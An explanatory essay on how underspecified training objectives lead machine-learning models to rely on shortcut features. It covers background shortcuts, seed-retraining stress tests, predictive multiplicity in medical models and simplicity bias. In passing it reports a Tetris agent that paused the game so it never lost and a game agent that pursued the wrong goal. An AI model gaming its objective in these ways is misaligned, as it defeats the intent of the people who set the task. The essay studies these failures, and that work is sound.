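# How underspecified objectives make AI systems depend on unintended features

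## What an objective tells a learning system and what it leaves unsaid

In machine learning, engineers collect examples of a task, choose a formula (the objective) that scores how well a program handles them, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the program until it scores well. In most applications the objective scores only the program's answers, so it doesn't specify which features of the input the program should use to reach them. Trained systems often come to depend on features that nobody intended them to use. They do well as long as those features correlate with the right answer, and fail when the correlation breaks.

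Suppose engineers train a classifier to label photographs "cow" or "camel", using 10,000 labelled photographs, 5,000 of each animal. Nearly every cow stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand, because that is where people usually photograph them. After training, someone shows the classifier a cow on a beach, and it outputs "camel".

The population of cases from which the engineers drew their photographs is the training distribution, and the objective is an average over it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write it in the standard form:

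$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Here $P$ is the training distribution, $X$ a photograph, $Y$ its correct label, $f(X)$ the classifier's answer, and $\ell$ the loss, a penalty that grows as the answer gets worse. Nobody can average the loss over the whole population, so training averages it over the collected examples. The formula includes the classifier's answers but not how it reached them, such as whether it answered "cow" because of the shape of the head or the green at the bottom of the picture.

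Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1% of the cows stand on sand and 1% of the camels on grass. A rule that uses only the background then mislabels 100 of the 10,000 photographs. A rule that uses the animal gets those 100 right, but suppose it mislabels 100 others in which the animal is blurred or half hidden. Both rules are right 99% of the time, so they score the same if the loss simply counts mistakes. In new photographs of cows on a beach, the background rule gets every label wrong, while the animal rule should do about as well as before.

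Engineers normally check a trained classifier with a held-out test, which measures its accuracy on photographs set aside at random before training. The test catches a program that has only memorised its examples. It can't distinguish the background rule from the animal rule, because the photographs set aside contain the same small share of exceptions. D'Amour and colleagues describe passing such a test as a kind of contract that covers average performance on future cases from the same distribution. The contract doesn't cover photographs taken on beaches. A distribution shift is any difference between the cases a system meets in use and those in its training distribution.

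The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial labelling service on three photographs of cows. For cows on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For one of the two seaside photographs, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", and for the other, the closest label was "mammal". The paper's main experiment is better evidence than three photographs. It used wildlife cameras that stay fixed in one place, so each location has its own unchanging background. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations had a 19% error rate on new pictures from those locations and a 41% error rate at nine new locations, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled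 at new locations, so the scenery outside the crop can't be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations.

### Why nobody can list the features that should count

Core features are the features that designers intend a system to use. For the cow, these might include the head, the hide and the absence of a hump. It is hard to fix the beach failure by writing down the core features and making the classifier use them, because a designer who could state in full what makes a picture a picture of a cow would hardly need machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) observes that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why engineers estimate it from examples. The examples are then the system's only guide to the intended solution, and they convey little of it. *Navigating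 Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a classifier for land and water birds receives images and labels, with no information about what defines either type of bird.

One difficulty with the seemingly more modest option of forbidding particular features, such as grass or sand, is that a model can infer a forbidden feature from others. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon developed from past human decisions and that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

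The designers also have to think of the feature first. Some features are easy to anticipate. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which examines models that match images with text, gives zebras in grassland and sharks in water as examples of the background associations that still mislead such models. Others are found only by looking for them. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) considered it impractical to annotate every candidate feature in web-scale training data, so they started from 11,225 questions about images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o itself, then human annotators, then a check with synthetic images narrowed these down to 124 errors that came from a misleading association. For instance, an umbrella, which few designers would have thought to list, can lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy in a picture with visible sunshine. All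 15 models in the study did worse than random guessing on the 124 original images, partly because the images were selected from those GPT-4o had already got wrong.

A more recent method searches for unintended features without waiting for errors. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) have an image-and-text model rank a collection of photographs for a query such as "person". A second model captions the photographs, and the researchers compare what appears in the top-ranked ones with what appears in the whole collection. For one model, photographs with "Asian woman" in the caption were 18.7 percentage points more common at the top than overall, although the query specifies neither race nor gender. Twenty such attributes shifted by more than five points in at least one of the five models they tested. The method can find only what a captioning model puts into words, so it would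 miss a faint texture.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues gave the problem its usual name, shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to carry over to more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind, so a held-out test detects the failure. A shortcut passes the held-out test and fails only after a distribution shift, whereas the intended rule works in both settings.

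Their demonstration uses small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: one based on shape, one based on the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and one based on location. People would use shape, but a simple three-layer network learned the location rule. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout and dropped to random guessing when the researchers changed the locations. The training data gave it no way to tell which rule they intended. A convolutional network, a design that processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have learned the location rule. So which rule a network learns depends on its design as well as its objective.

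The phenomenon is much older than neural networks. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

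The public demonstrations had worked like a held-out test, with new questions each time and the questioner always in view. Machine-learning researchers now call it a "Clever Hans effect" when a model gets right answers from an unintended cue. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) expresses this as a formula. Training is meant to find a function $f(x)$ of the relevant features, but if a cue $z$ correlates with the label in the training data, training may instead return $f(x) = g(z)$, a function of the cue alone.

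### Three faults that people confuse

"The objective was wrong" can mean at least three things, and they call for different repairs.

An objective can reward the wrong thing. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost. Something similar would happen to the cow classifier if careless annotators labelled every picture of a pasture "cow", because the background rule would then score better than the animal rule. Data can have this effect even when no one is careless. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image did not show, in which case a classifier needed the ink to get the best possible score. The ink would be missing in use, when the classifier is supposed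 to inform the doctor's judgement.

An objective can also omit something people value. Suppose a farm uses the cow classifier to dispense feed, and camel feed is poisonous to cows but cow feed is harmless to camels. A loss that counts both mistakes equally leaves out the difference the farmer cares about most. Two classifiers could have the same score even though one would kill far more cows, and the farmer would notice this even with the animals in their usual surroundings.

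Finally, an objective can be underspecified, meaning that several rules satisfy it equally well, although systems following them would behave differently in some other setting. This can happen even if the scoring has no errors on the training distribution. The animal rule gets as good a score as any other, but training may still return the background rule because it scores equally well.

One way to diagnose a case is to ask how the intended system would score on the objective. If an unintended system would score higher, the objective rewards the wrong thing, and more data of the same kind will only strengthen the preference for the unintended system. If the two would score equally and differ only in new settings, the objective is underspecified. This second case is more hopeful, because D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that pushing training towards the intended rule need not reduce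 held-out accuracy. An omission differs from both in that people can see what is missing in ordinary training cases. Real systems can have more than one fault at once. For example, Amazon's hiring tool learned to imitate past decisions, which was arguably the wrong target, and imitation gave no weight to treating men and women equally.

The literature on AI risk uses slightly different vocabulary for underspecified objectives and omitted values. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a flawed specification from a correct one under which a system still learns to pursue an unintended goal competently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates the second case with a game-playing agent that is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin, but learns to go to the end of the level instead. The two goals were strongly correlated in training,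 so this is close to underspecification in the sense above. However, the same paper uses "under-specification" for a common cause of *mis*specified goals, which are goals that fail to capture what people want. That usage is closer to omission.

### What "spurious" means

Much of this literature calls the link between grass and cows a "spurious correlation", but the phrase has no agreed meaning. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from coincidence or a common cause. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. In 126 papers, a correlation was called spurious because it fails to generalise to new data, in 104 because the feature is irrelevant to the task, in 80 because using it does harm, and in 53 because a human wouldn't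 use it (a paper could count more than once). In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) find a similar split over the word "shortcut", which can mean a feature that fails under distribution shift, one with no causal link to the label, or one that small adversarial changes to the input can destroy.

A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses and not in another. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Both depend on the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable and someone could use moonlight to predict the tide. Online text that mentions minority groups does contain more abuse, because those groups are its targets. That correlation is also stable, but a toxicity filter that relies on it will still penalise innocent mentions.

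The data also cannot settle which features count as spurious. Steinmann and colleagues note that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird itself the spurious one. Defining spurious features as those that fail to generalise requires a similar decision about where the system should work, since, as Bell and Wang observe, no correlation holds in every conceivable distribution. Someone must make that decision even with a formal definition. Li and colleagues call a feature core if any two inputs share its value exactly when they share a label. In a set of photographs with no cows on sand and no camels on grass, the background meets this definition as well as the animal does, and it fails only if the space of possible inputs includes cases such as cows on beaches.

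Here, a spurious association is one between an unintended feature and the right answer that holds in training but not in every setting where people will use the system. A shortcut is the unintended feature in such an association, or a rule based on that feature. These definitions depend on intent and use, not on causation. So the background rule is a shortcut for a classifier that will be used on images of cows on beaches, but not for one that will be used only on images of cows on grass and camels on sand.

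## Many different models can satisfy the same objective

The background rule and the animal rule get the same score on the cow and camel photographs, and so do other rules. A classifier could use the animal in some pictures and the background in others, or combine the two in any proportion. A neural network with millions of adjustable weights can represent a vast number of these mixed rules, and many of them score about equally well.

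D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar risk, where risk is the average loss $R(f)$ on the training distribution. They leave "similar" informal. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, make it explicit with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. They use the loss measured on a test set, but the same definition in terms of risk is:

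$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains every model that the chosen design can represent, and $\mathcal{F}^*$ is the near-optimal set. If the loss is the fraction of mistakes and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, then $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains every model whose accuracy is within a tenth of a percentage point of the best. The near-optimal set can include models that training would never reach.

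The held-out test gives each model a single number, which can't be used to choose between two models that share it. The choice often depends on the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Rerunning the same program with another seed produces another member of the set. The objective gives no reason to prefer one member over another, but they aren't all equally likely, because training favours some kinds of model over others. More photographs of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of each model's risk, but wouldn't help choose between two models with equal risk.

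### Predicting the peak of an epidemic

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example has only two unknown numbers, so the calculation fits on a page. It uses a standard model of an epidemic in a population of $N$ people, of whom $S$ are still susceptible and $I$ are currently infected:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S I}{N} - \frac{I}{D}$$

The number $\beta$ is how many people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and $D$ is how many days an infection lasts on average. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

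$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Infections therefore grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ grows at $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ a day. So does a disease with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, since $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$. In a city of a million people with 10 infections at the start, both models predict about 164 current infections after two weeks.

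They disagree about the peak. Infections stop rising when new infections balance recoveries, which happens when $S/N = 1/R_0$, where $R_0 = \beta D$ is the number of people that one case infects in a fully susceptible population. To find how many are infected at that moment, divide the second equation by the first and integrate from a start at which nearly everyone is susceptible:

$$\frac{I}{N} = 1 - \frac{S}{N} + \frac{1}{R_0}\ln\frac{S}{N}$$

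Putting in $S/N = 1/R_0$ gives the peak:

$$\frac{I_{\max}}{N} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}$$

The first disease has $R_0 = 3$ and a peak of about 30%, or 300,000 people ill at once. The second has $R_0 = 1.4$ and a peak of about 4.5%, or 45,000 people. These two are only points on a line, because any value of $D$ fits the early counts as long as $\beta = 0.2 + 1/D$:

| Duration $D$ (days) | $\beta$ | Early growth per day | $R_0$ | Peak share infected |
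|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 48% |

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data by step-by-step optimisation, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$. The early counts don't identify which pair of values is correct, although the equations are sound and one pair may describe the disease perfectly.

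A different kind of data would distinguish the two diseases. Each day, a tenth of the people infected with the first disease recover, compared with half of those infected with the second, so even a rough count of recoveries would be enough. Whether an objective is underspecified depends on what it scores as well as how many cases it covers.

### Data that favour the shortcut and data that leave the choice open

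Training can produce a classifier that fails on the beach even when there is no tie for the best score. In the cow example, the animal rule mislabelled 100 photographs in which the animal was blurred or half hidden, and the background rule got those right. A third rule could use the animal where it is clearly visible and the background where it isn't. That rule would get all 10,000 photographs right and beat both of the others. With these data, the best-scoring model has to use the background, and every model within half a percentage point of it would do so at least sometimes, because a model that ignored the background would make 100 mistakes and score a full point lower.

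Removing the blurred photographs, along with the few cows on sand and camels on grass, leaves a dataset on which the animal rule, the background rule and any mixture of the two are always right. The reduced data therefore don't favor any of these rules, whereas the original data conflict with the intended one.

D'Amour and colleagues make this distinction between structural failures, in which good held-out performance and the desired behaviour pull against each other, and failures due to underspecification, in which they don't. The difference comes down to how much a model loses by ignoring the shortcut $Z$:

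$$\delta = \min_{f\ \text{ignoring}\ Z} R(f) \;-\; \min_{f} R(f)$$

If $\delta$ is larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal set contains no model that ignores the shortcut. The doctors' ink marks around skin lesions could be such a shortcut. If $\delta$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the set can contain both models that ignore the shortcut and models that rely on it completely.

If the data conflict with the intended rule, every model that scores well depends on the shortcut, so models trained with different seeds should all fail in much the same way. If the data fit both rules equally well, the seed can determine how much a model relies on the shortcut. Models that differ only in their seed may then have the same held-out score but behave differently after a distribution shift. Large differences between such models are evidence that the objective was underspecified. Similar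 failures don't prove that the data favoured the shortcut, because training may lead to the shortcut every time even when the data fit both rules equally well.

Training data can fit more than one grammatical rule. To turn "My unicorn does move" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. Two rules fit this example: move the auxiliary verb of the main clause, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. They give different results for "My unicorn who can sing does move", where the second rule produces the ungrammatical "Can my unicorn who sing does move?" For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on data in which every question fitted both rules. They used 80 random seeds for each set-up, then tested the models on sentences that separate the rules. The scores clustered at two levels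 instead of around one average.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studies the same task and reports that accuracy on sentences like those in training was steady and nearly identical across seeds. Accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different answers varied from seed to seed, and in some runs it rose and fell during training as the network alternated between the rules. In those runs, the final rule depends partly on when training stops.

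With real data, we rarely know in advance whether different models can score equally well. One way to check is to force a model to behave as intended and see whether its score drops. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) did this with records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Clinicians expect that a later cancer stage never improves the predicted chance of survival if everything else about the patient stays the same. A neural network and a model built from decision trees both violated this expectation, and their curves of survival against stage had different shapes although they learned from the same data. When the researchers built the clinicians' expectations into the training of the tree-based model, it performed no worse. Models that met this requirement and models that violated it could therefore score equally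 well on the same data.

### Retraining the same model many times

To detect underspecification in real systems, D'Amour and colleagues keep the training data, network design and all settings fixed, and train the model repeatedly with different random seeds. They check that the resulting models have about the same held-out accuracy. Then they run a stress test, which evaluates one required behaviour that the held-out test doesn't cover. If the models differ much more on the stress test than on the held-out test, held-out accuracy doesn't determine that behaviour. Changing the seed produces only some of the possible near-optimal models, so a small spread in stress-test results doesn't rule out underspecification.

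The results date from 2020, and the models are now far out of date. The largest set of image classifiers was 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

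That is a 24-fold increase in spread, but nearly all of the fall in accuracy was common to all 50 models. Even a model two standard deviations above the average would get only about a quarter of the pixelated images right. The experiment shows that the seed affected a model's accuracy on pixelated images, but not that any seed would have produced a model that classified them well.

The researchers trained ten models to grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models performed similarly on images from the types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on images from a camera type they had never seen. Models that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records differed in how much their predictions changed when the researchers altered the recorded time of day and the laboratory tests, which reflect hospital routine as well as the patient's health.

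The language experiment used BERT, a model Google released in 2018. The researchers trained it from scratch five times and then adapted each copy 20 times, which gave 100 predictors for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To measure reliance on gender, they checked, for example, whether a predictor rated a sentence about a nurse as more similar to one about a woman than to one about a man. The strength of this association varied widely among predictors of similar accuracy. Both rounds of training contributed to this variation, so someone who downloads a pretrained model and adapts it carefully may still inherit the effects of an arbitrary choice made in the first round.

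The genetic experiment used risk scores, which add up the effects of many DNA variants to predict a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye. Variants that sit close together tend to be inherited together, so within one population a researcher can often use any of several neighbours as the marker for a region. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 scores by choosing among such neighbours at random, rather than by varying the seed of a neural network. They then ranked the scores by their error on British people and again by their error on a group the study labelled "non-British". The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.135, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation.

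This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method was meant to produce scores that do about equally well on British people. Their order in that group therefore reflects tiny differences and a good deal of chance, and would be a poor guide to almost anything. Still, the figure shows that picking the score that does best in one population is hardly better than picking at random for use in the other.

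The evidence was weakest for skin conditions. The researchers trained ten classifiers and compared their accuracy on patients with different skin types. Accuracy seemed to vary more between classifiers on some skin types than overall, but the statistical tests didn't clearly rule out chance. Ten models also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If their results follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value. The same is true of the ten retinal models.

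### Whether the differences are real

Accuracy on a finite test set depends partly on chance, so some of the variation between seeds could come from which images happen to be in the test set. Jordan (2023) examined this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* using hundreds of thousands of trained networks, including 60,000 full-length training runs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. The most and least accurate of those runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set.

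Jordan then split the test pictures in half. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. An engineer who trains many copies and keeps the top scorer is therefore mostly choosing a model that got lucky on those particular test pictures.

To estimate the genuine variation, Jordan takes the variance in test error between runs and subtracts what would remain if each run's mistakes on the $n$ test images were independent coin flips:

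$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_i)\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_S$ is a run's error rate on the whole test set, and $\mathrm{err}_i$ is 1 if the run gets image $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the genuine standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary images. It was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large, on ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same categories. With that much variation, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ in accuracy on sketches by over a point on average.

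This is better evidence for D'Amour and colleagues' central claim than their own image experiment, because it removes the effect of which examples happened to be in the test set. The networks really were almost equally good on the training distribution, but they differed after a shift. The differences were much smaller than the 2.4 points for pixelated images, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of shift. Jordan could not explain why the extra variation appears.

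Models trained for the same objective sometimes perform differently even on cases like those in training. When Jordan adapted the larger version of BERT to a small task 1,000 times, the standard deviation of the scores on such cases was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. Some runs had gone badly. Models that differ this much don't belong in the same near-optimal set unless the tolerance is very wide, and their disagreements on a stress test may not result from several models satisfying the objective equally well.

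### Equal accuracy, different answers for the same person

Two models can have the same accuracy but make mistakes on different cases. If each is wrong about 10% of patients, they could disagree about as many as 20%. Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. They call the set of these models, $\mathcal{F}^*$, a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it slightly differently, as all models whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of that of a satisfactory reference model. Disagreement within the set about individual cases is called predictive multiplicity.

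Much of the 2025 and 2026 work that repeats the retraining test studies this disagreement, especially in medicine. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 classifiers on scans, X-rays and blood-cell images. The 50 models in each set-up differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiment of 1,000 models, only two were statistically distinguishable from the best model in their group.

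The share of cases on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one set-up with blood cells to 50% for one with breast ultrasound. The 50% figure is alarming, but it includes cases where only one model differed from the rest. In another ultrasound set-up, the test could not distinguish the models even though their accuracies differed by up to 16 points, which suggests that there were too few test images to establish that the models were equally good.

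Lockfisch and colleagues also found that disagreement fell when accuracy rose. A larger network raised accuracy on breast ultrasound from 84.7% to 89.1% and increased the share of cases with unanimous predictions by 12.8 percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement barely changed. This pattern is mathematically expected if the share of networks choosing a label matches how often that label is correct, because two independently trained networks then disagree about as often as a single network is wrong. Better models therefore give fewer arbitrary answers, at least on the kind of cases they trained on.

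Miller and Blume looked at predicted risks instead of labels. They trained each of several models 100 times, first on simulated patients and then on data from a trial of heart-attack treatments. In the simulation with 500 training patients, when only the random seed changed, a two-layer neural network's predictions for a person with a true risk between 40% and 50% typically covered a range of 14 percentage points. When the researchers also drew new training patients each time, the range was 49 points. The paper describes the two effects as comparable, but these figures don't support that, since the range from changing the seed alone is only a little over a quarter of the range from changing both.

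A logistic regression fitted with a deterministic method gave identical predictions every time it was fitted to the same data, and its overall accuracy was about the same as the neural network's. In the heart-attack data, the network's predictions varied most for patients at high risk. Most of these patients' risks were far above the 7% threshold for treatment, so the variation often didn't change the decision.

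The choice of method can matter more than the random seed. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) built five models to detect deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, in 6,087 patients. Three of them scored 0.84 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. The researchers then flagged patients using a risk threshold of 2%, chosen low because a missed clot can kill. A plain logistic regression caught 98% of the clots, while a neural network with the same score caught 82%. A variant of the regression flagged every patient, so it caught all the clots but was useless for distinguishing between patients. The ranking measure ignores whether the risks themselves are too high or too low, so a measure that checked this would reveal part of the disagreement. But the plain regression and the neural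 network both gave fairly accurate risks and still differed near the threshold.

None of these three medical studies tested models under a distribution shift. They confirm that arbitrary choices affect individual patients, but models can disagree about a patient without using different features. Two models may weigh the same evidence almost identically and still give a borderline patient scores on opposite sides of a threshold.

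In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights. They then used standard methods to estimate which features of a person most influenced each prediction. Networks of similar accuracy often gave conflicting explanations for the same person, so a loan applicant could receive different reasons depending on the starting weights. These methods give only a rough picture of what a network uses. The researchers also left out common techniques that restrain a network during training, because those might have reduced the variation.

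The full extent of disagreement is hard to measure because nobody can list every model in the set for a large network. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studies predictions of whether people will reoffend, notes that researchers have to sample the set or search it for models with particular properties. The measured disagreement then depends on the sample. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two clinical models and found a notable gap in 5.7% of patient subgroups. With five models, at least one pair differed in 42.4% of subgroups, though not all five were close enough in accuracy to count as near-optimal. The order of the most affected subgroups in one part of the data also had almost no relation to the order in another (rank correlation 0.032).

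Two other studies suggest that the problem is manageable. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that similarly accurate models disagreed on up to half of all cases, but that a fairly small subset of the models contained most of this disagreement. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found something similar with employment data. A small sample of models closely matched the disagreement in a set of roughly two million, as long as the researchers varied both the training data and the model's parameters. This suggests that a test that changes only the random seed will usually underestimate the disagreement.

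### Language models

Researchers can rarely afford to train a large language model from scratch 50 times, so the evidence on seeds comes mostly from smaller models or from adapting a model that is already trained. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that differently seeded models assigned to each next word. The models became more alike early in training and then less alike. The larger ones later slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words than on rare words and content words. This suggests that the seed has less influence on larger models when the text is ordinary. It doesn't establish whether larger models also agree on unusual inputs, where reliance on a shortcut would show.

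*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives a more recent example, though with only three seeds. The researchers adapted a 35-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning in Greek. Test scores differed more between seeds than after any change to the data or training recipe, yet all three versions reasoned entirely in Greek and at nearly the same length. A plausible explanation is that the training examples showed the language and length directly, so every good solution had to reproduce them, but specified less about how to reach a correct answer.

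## Why training tends to settle on the shortcut

When several rules score equally well, the random seed can affect which one a network learns, but in many experiments nearly every run ends with the shortcut. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A feature that reduces the loss early therefore has an advantage over one that would reduce it just as much later.

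### Predictivity and availability

A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the correct label in the training data, and its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. Grass usually covers more of a photograph than the cow does, so it may be more available even if it is slightly less predictive. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built datasets in which they could vary predictivity and availability separately.

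Each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$ and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. Each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $+\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other. Predictivity is how often the sign of the number matches the label. A predictivity of 0.90 requires $\mu = 1.28$, and 0.85 requires $\mu = 1.04$. The network receives a list of 100 numbers that mixes the two features:

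$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are fixed random directions of length 1, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are scaling factors. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without making it more predictive.

As with the blurred cows and camels, the most accurate classifier uses both features, so some reliance on the shortcut is correct. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, and the correlation of 0.6 that the researchers built in, the best classifier gives the shortcut about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature. It is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore count only the excess:

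$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Reliance is how closely a classifier's answers follow the sign of $z_s$, minus how closely they follow the sign of $z_c$, on a grid of 900 test points. A bias of zero means the network uses the shortcut exactly as much as the statistics justify.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, networks relied more on the one with the larger scaling factor. They even relied more on a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than on a core feature with 0.90 when the shortcut's scaling factor was 64 times as large. Deeper networks had a larger bias on that dataset.

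Linear models had almost no bias toward the amplified feature. A linear model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the weights that minimise the loss cancel the scaling, so the amplified feature gets a smaller weight. Most neural networks put a nonlinear function between their layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding a single layer with such a function was enough to produce the bias.

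Hermann and colleagues also proved a version of this for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $\alpha\mu$, so a large enough scaling factor can make up for lower predictivity. The proof uses several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity. The proof shows which feature has the advantage but gives little information about how big that advantage is.

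Linear networks can still depend on shortcuts when the data are unbalanced. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied data in which examples with the shortcut form much larger clusters than examples without it. In the simplest case, the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin. The best linear fit then gives each direction a weight of

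$$w = \frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster has 95% of the examples and another has 5%. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, their weights are 0.49 and 0.05. If the clusters are very tight, both weights are close to 1 and the imbalance stops mattering. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because these weights are the ones that minimise the loss on unbalanced data, and Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that optimum.

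To test availability in images, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label. A standard image network relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it was less predictive than the smaller shape's. This could help explain why backgrounds often become shortcuts.

### How one feature crowds out another

Networks sometimes ignore a core feature altogether. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets with several features, each of which alone predicted the label perfectly. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the two labels needs. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left. If they alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

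The networks used only the simplest feature. When the researchers shuffled its values among the test examples, accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even in a dataset with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

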